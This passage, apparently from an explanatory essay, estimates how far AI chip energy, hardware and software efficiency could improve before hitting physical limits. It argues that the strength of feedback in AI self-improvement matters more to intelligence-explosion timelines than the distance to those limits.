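The estimate for chip technology is based on the Landauer limit, and the estimate for chip production is based on available energy. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity when Davidson and colleagues wrote in February 2025, and they thought that share could rise about 100-fold. They also calculated that solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 300,000-fold increase in the energy available for AI chips.

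AI has already used some of this room for growth. If it now draws 30 gigawatts, it uses close to 1% of the world's electricity. The 3,000-fold increase in energy would take more than half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, so people would probably choose to stop well before that point.

The software figure is the largest and the least certain. Davidson and colleagues began with an estimate that a person's brain does about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. They assumed that a future model, GPT-6, would take 10²⁹ operations to train. If each operation were equally useful, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which gives the first five orders of magnitude.

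They then argued that brains are far from the best possible learners. People spend little of their lives on focused study, the quality of what they learn from could be much higher, and evolution had to build brains within the constraints of biology. Davidson estimated that these factors add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with 13 in the middle. The later Forethought essay gives about 12.

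The first step depends on two uncertain numbers. Estimates of the brain's processing speed differ by a factor of 1,000, and the training requirement was a guess about a model that didn't exist yet. If training a model as capable as the best human experts took no more than the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4, the first five orders of magnitude would shrink to fewer than three.

James Tillman, also a researcher at Forethought, doubts part of the second step. In Forethought's November 2026 podcast, he and Davidson discussed an estimate based on "Chinchilla scaling," Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for balancing a model's size against its training text. By that rule, the human brain is much too large for the amount it learns. The ideal brain for the same number of operations would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

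This extrapolates the rule far beyond the language-model experiments it comes from, and nobody has tested whether something the size of a bee's brain can reach human ability. If each of a honeybee's roughly one billion connections between neurons stored 2 bits, the amount Allen-Zhu and Li measured per parameter in language models, its brain could hold about 250 megabytes of facts, no matter how much training it received. Much of the estimated room for improvement may therefore not exist, although the brain's other inefficiencies would still leave some.

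### Why a distant ceiling settles little

Yampolskiy argued in 2015 that self-improvement can't go on forever because computing has physical limits, and that systems with different initial designs should become more alike as they approach those limits. He compared self-improvement to running a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, on its own code. The first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain.

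The limits are real, but the argument has little bearing on the period when an intelligence explosion would happen. Two systems millions of times less efficient than physics allows need not resemble each other yet. Even at the limit, they could run very different programs on equally efficient chips. The compiler also stops improving for a different reason, which is that its own method can find no more improvements, long before it reaches any physical limit. An AI lab could get stuck in the same way while still 12 orders of magnitude short of the physical limit.

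The value of r matters far more than the distance to the ceiling. Suppose software efficiency can improve by 13 orders of magnitude, or about 43 doublings, and the first doubling takes six months, as in the earlier example. If r is 1.5 and training causes no delay, the lab reaches the ceiling in under two and a half years. If r is 0.8, the same improvement takes about 4,500 years.

Burtsev's scenarios also share one ceiling, yet the time from human-level AI to superintelligence ranges from 53 years to less than six months, depending on the strength of the feedback. In that model, research gets harder as a system nears the ceiling, so acceleration must end before the system reaches it. A ceiling can prevent acceleration from starting only if it is close enough to make research much harder from the beginning.

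An explosion could also begin even if the limit on software efficiency were fairly low. If r stayed at 1.5 but algorithms could become only a thousand times as efficient as they were at the start, the lab would reach that limit after about 26 months.
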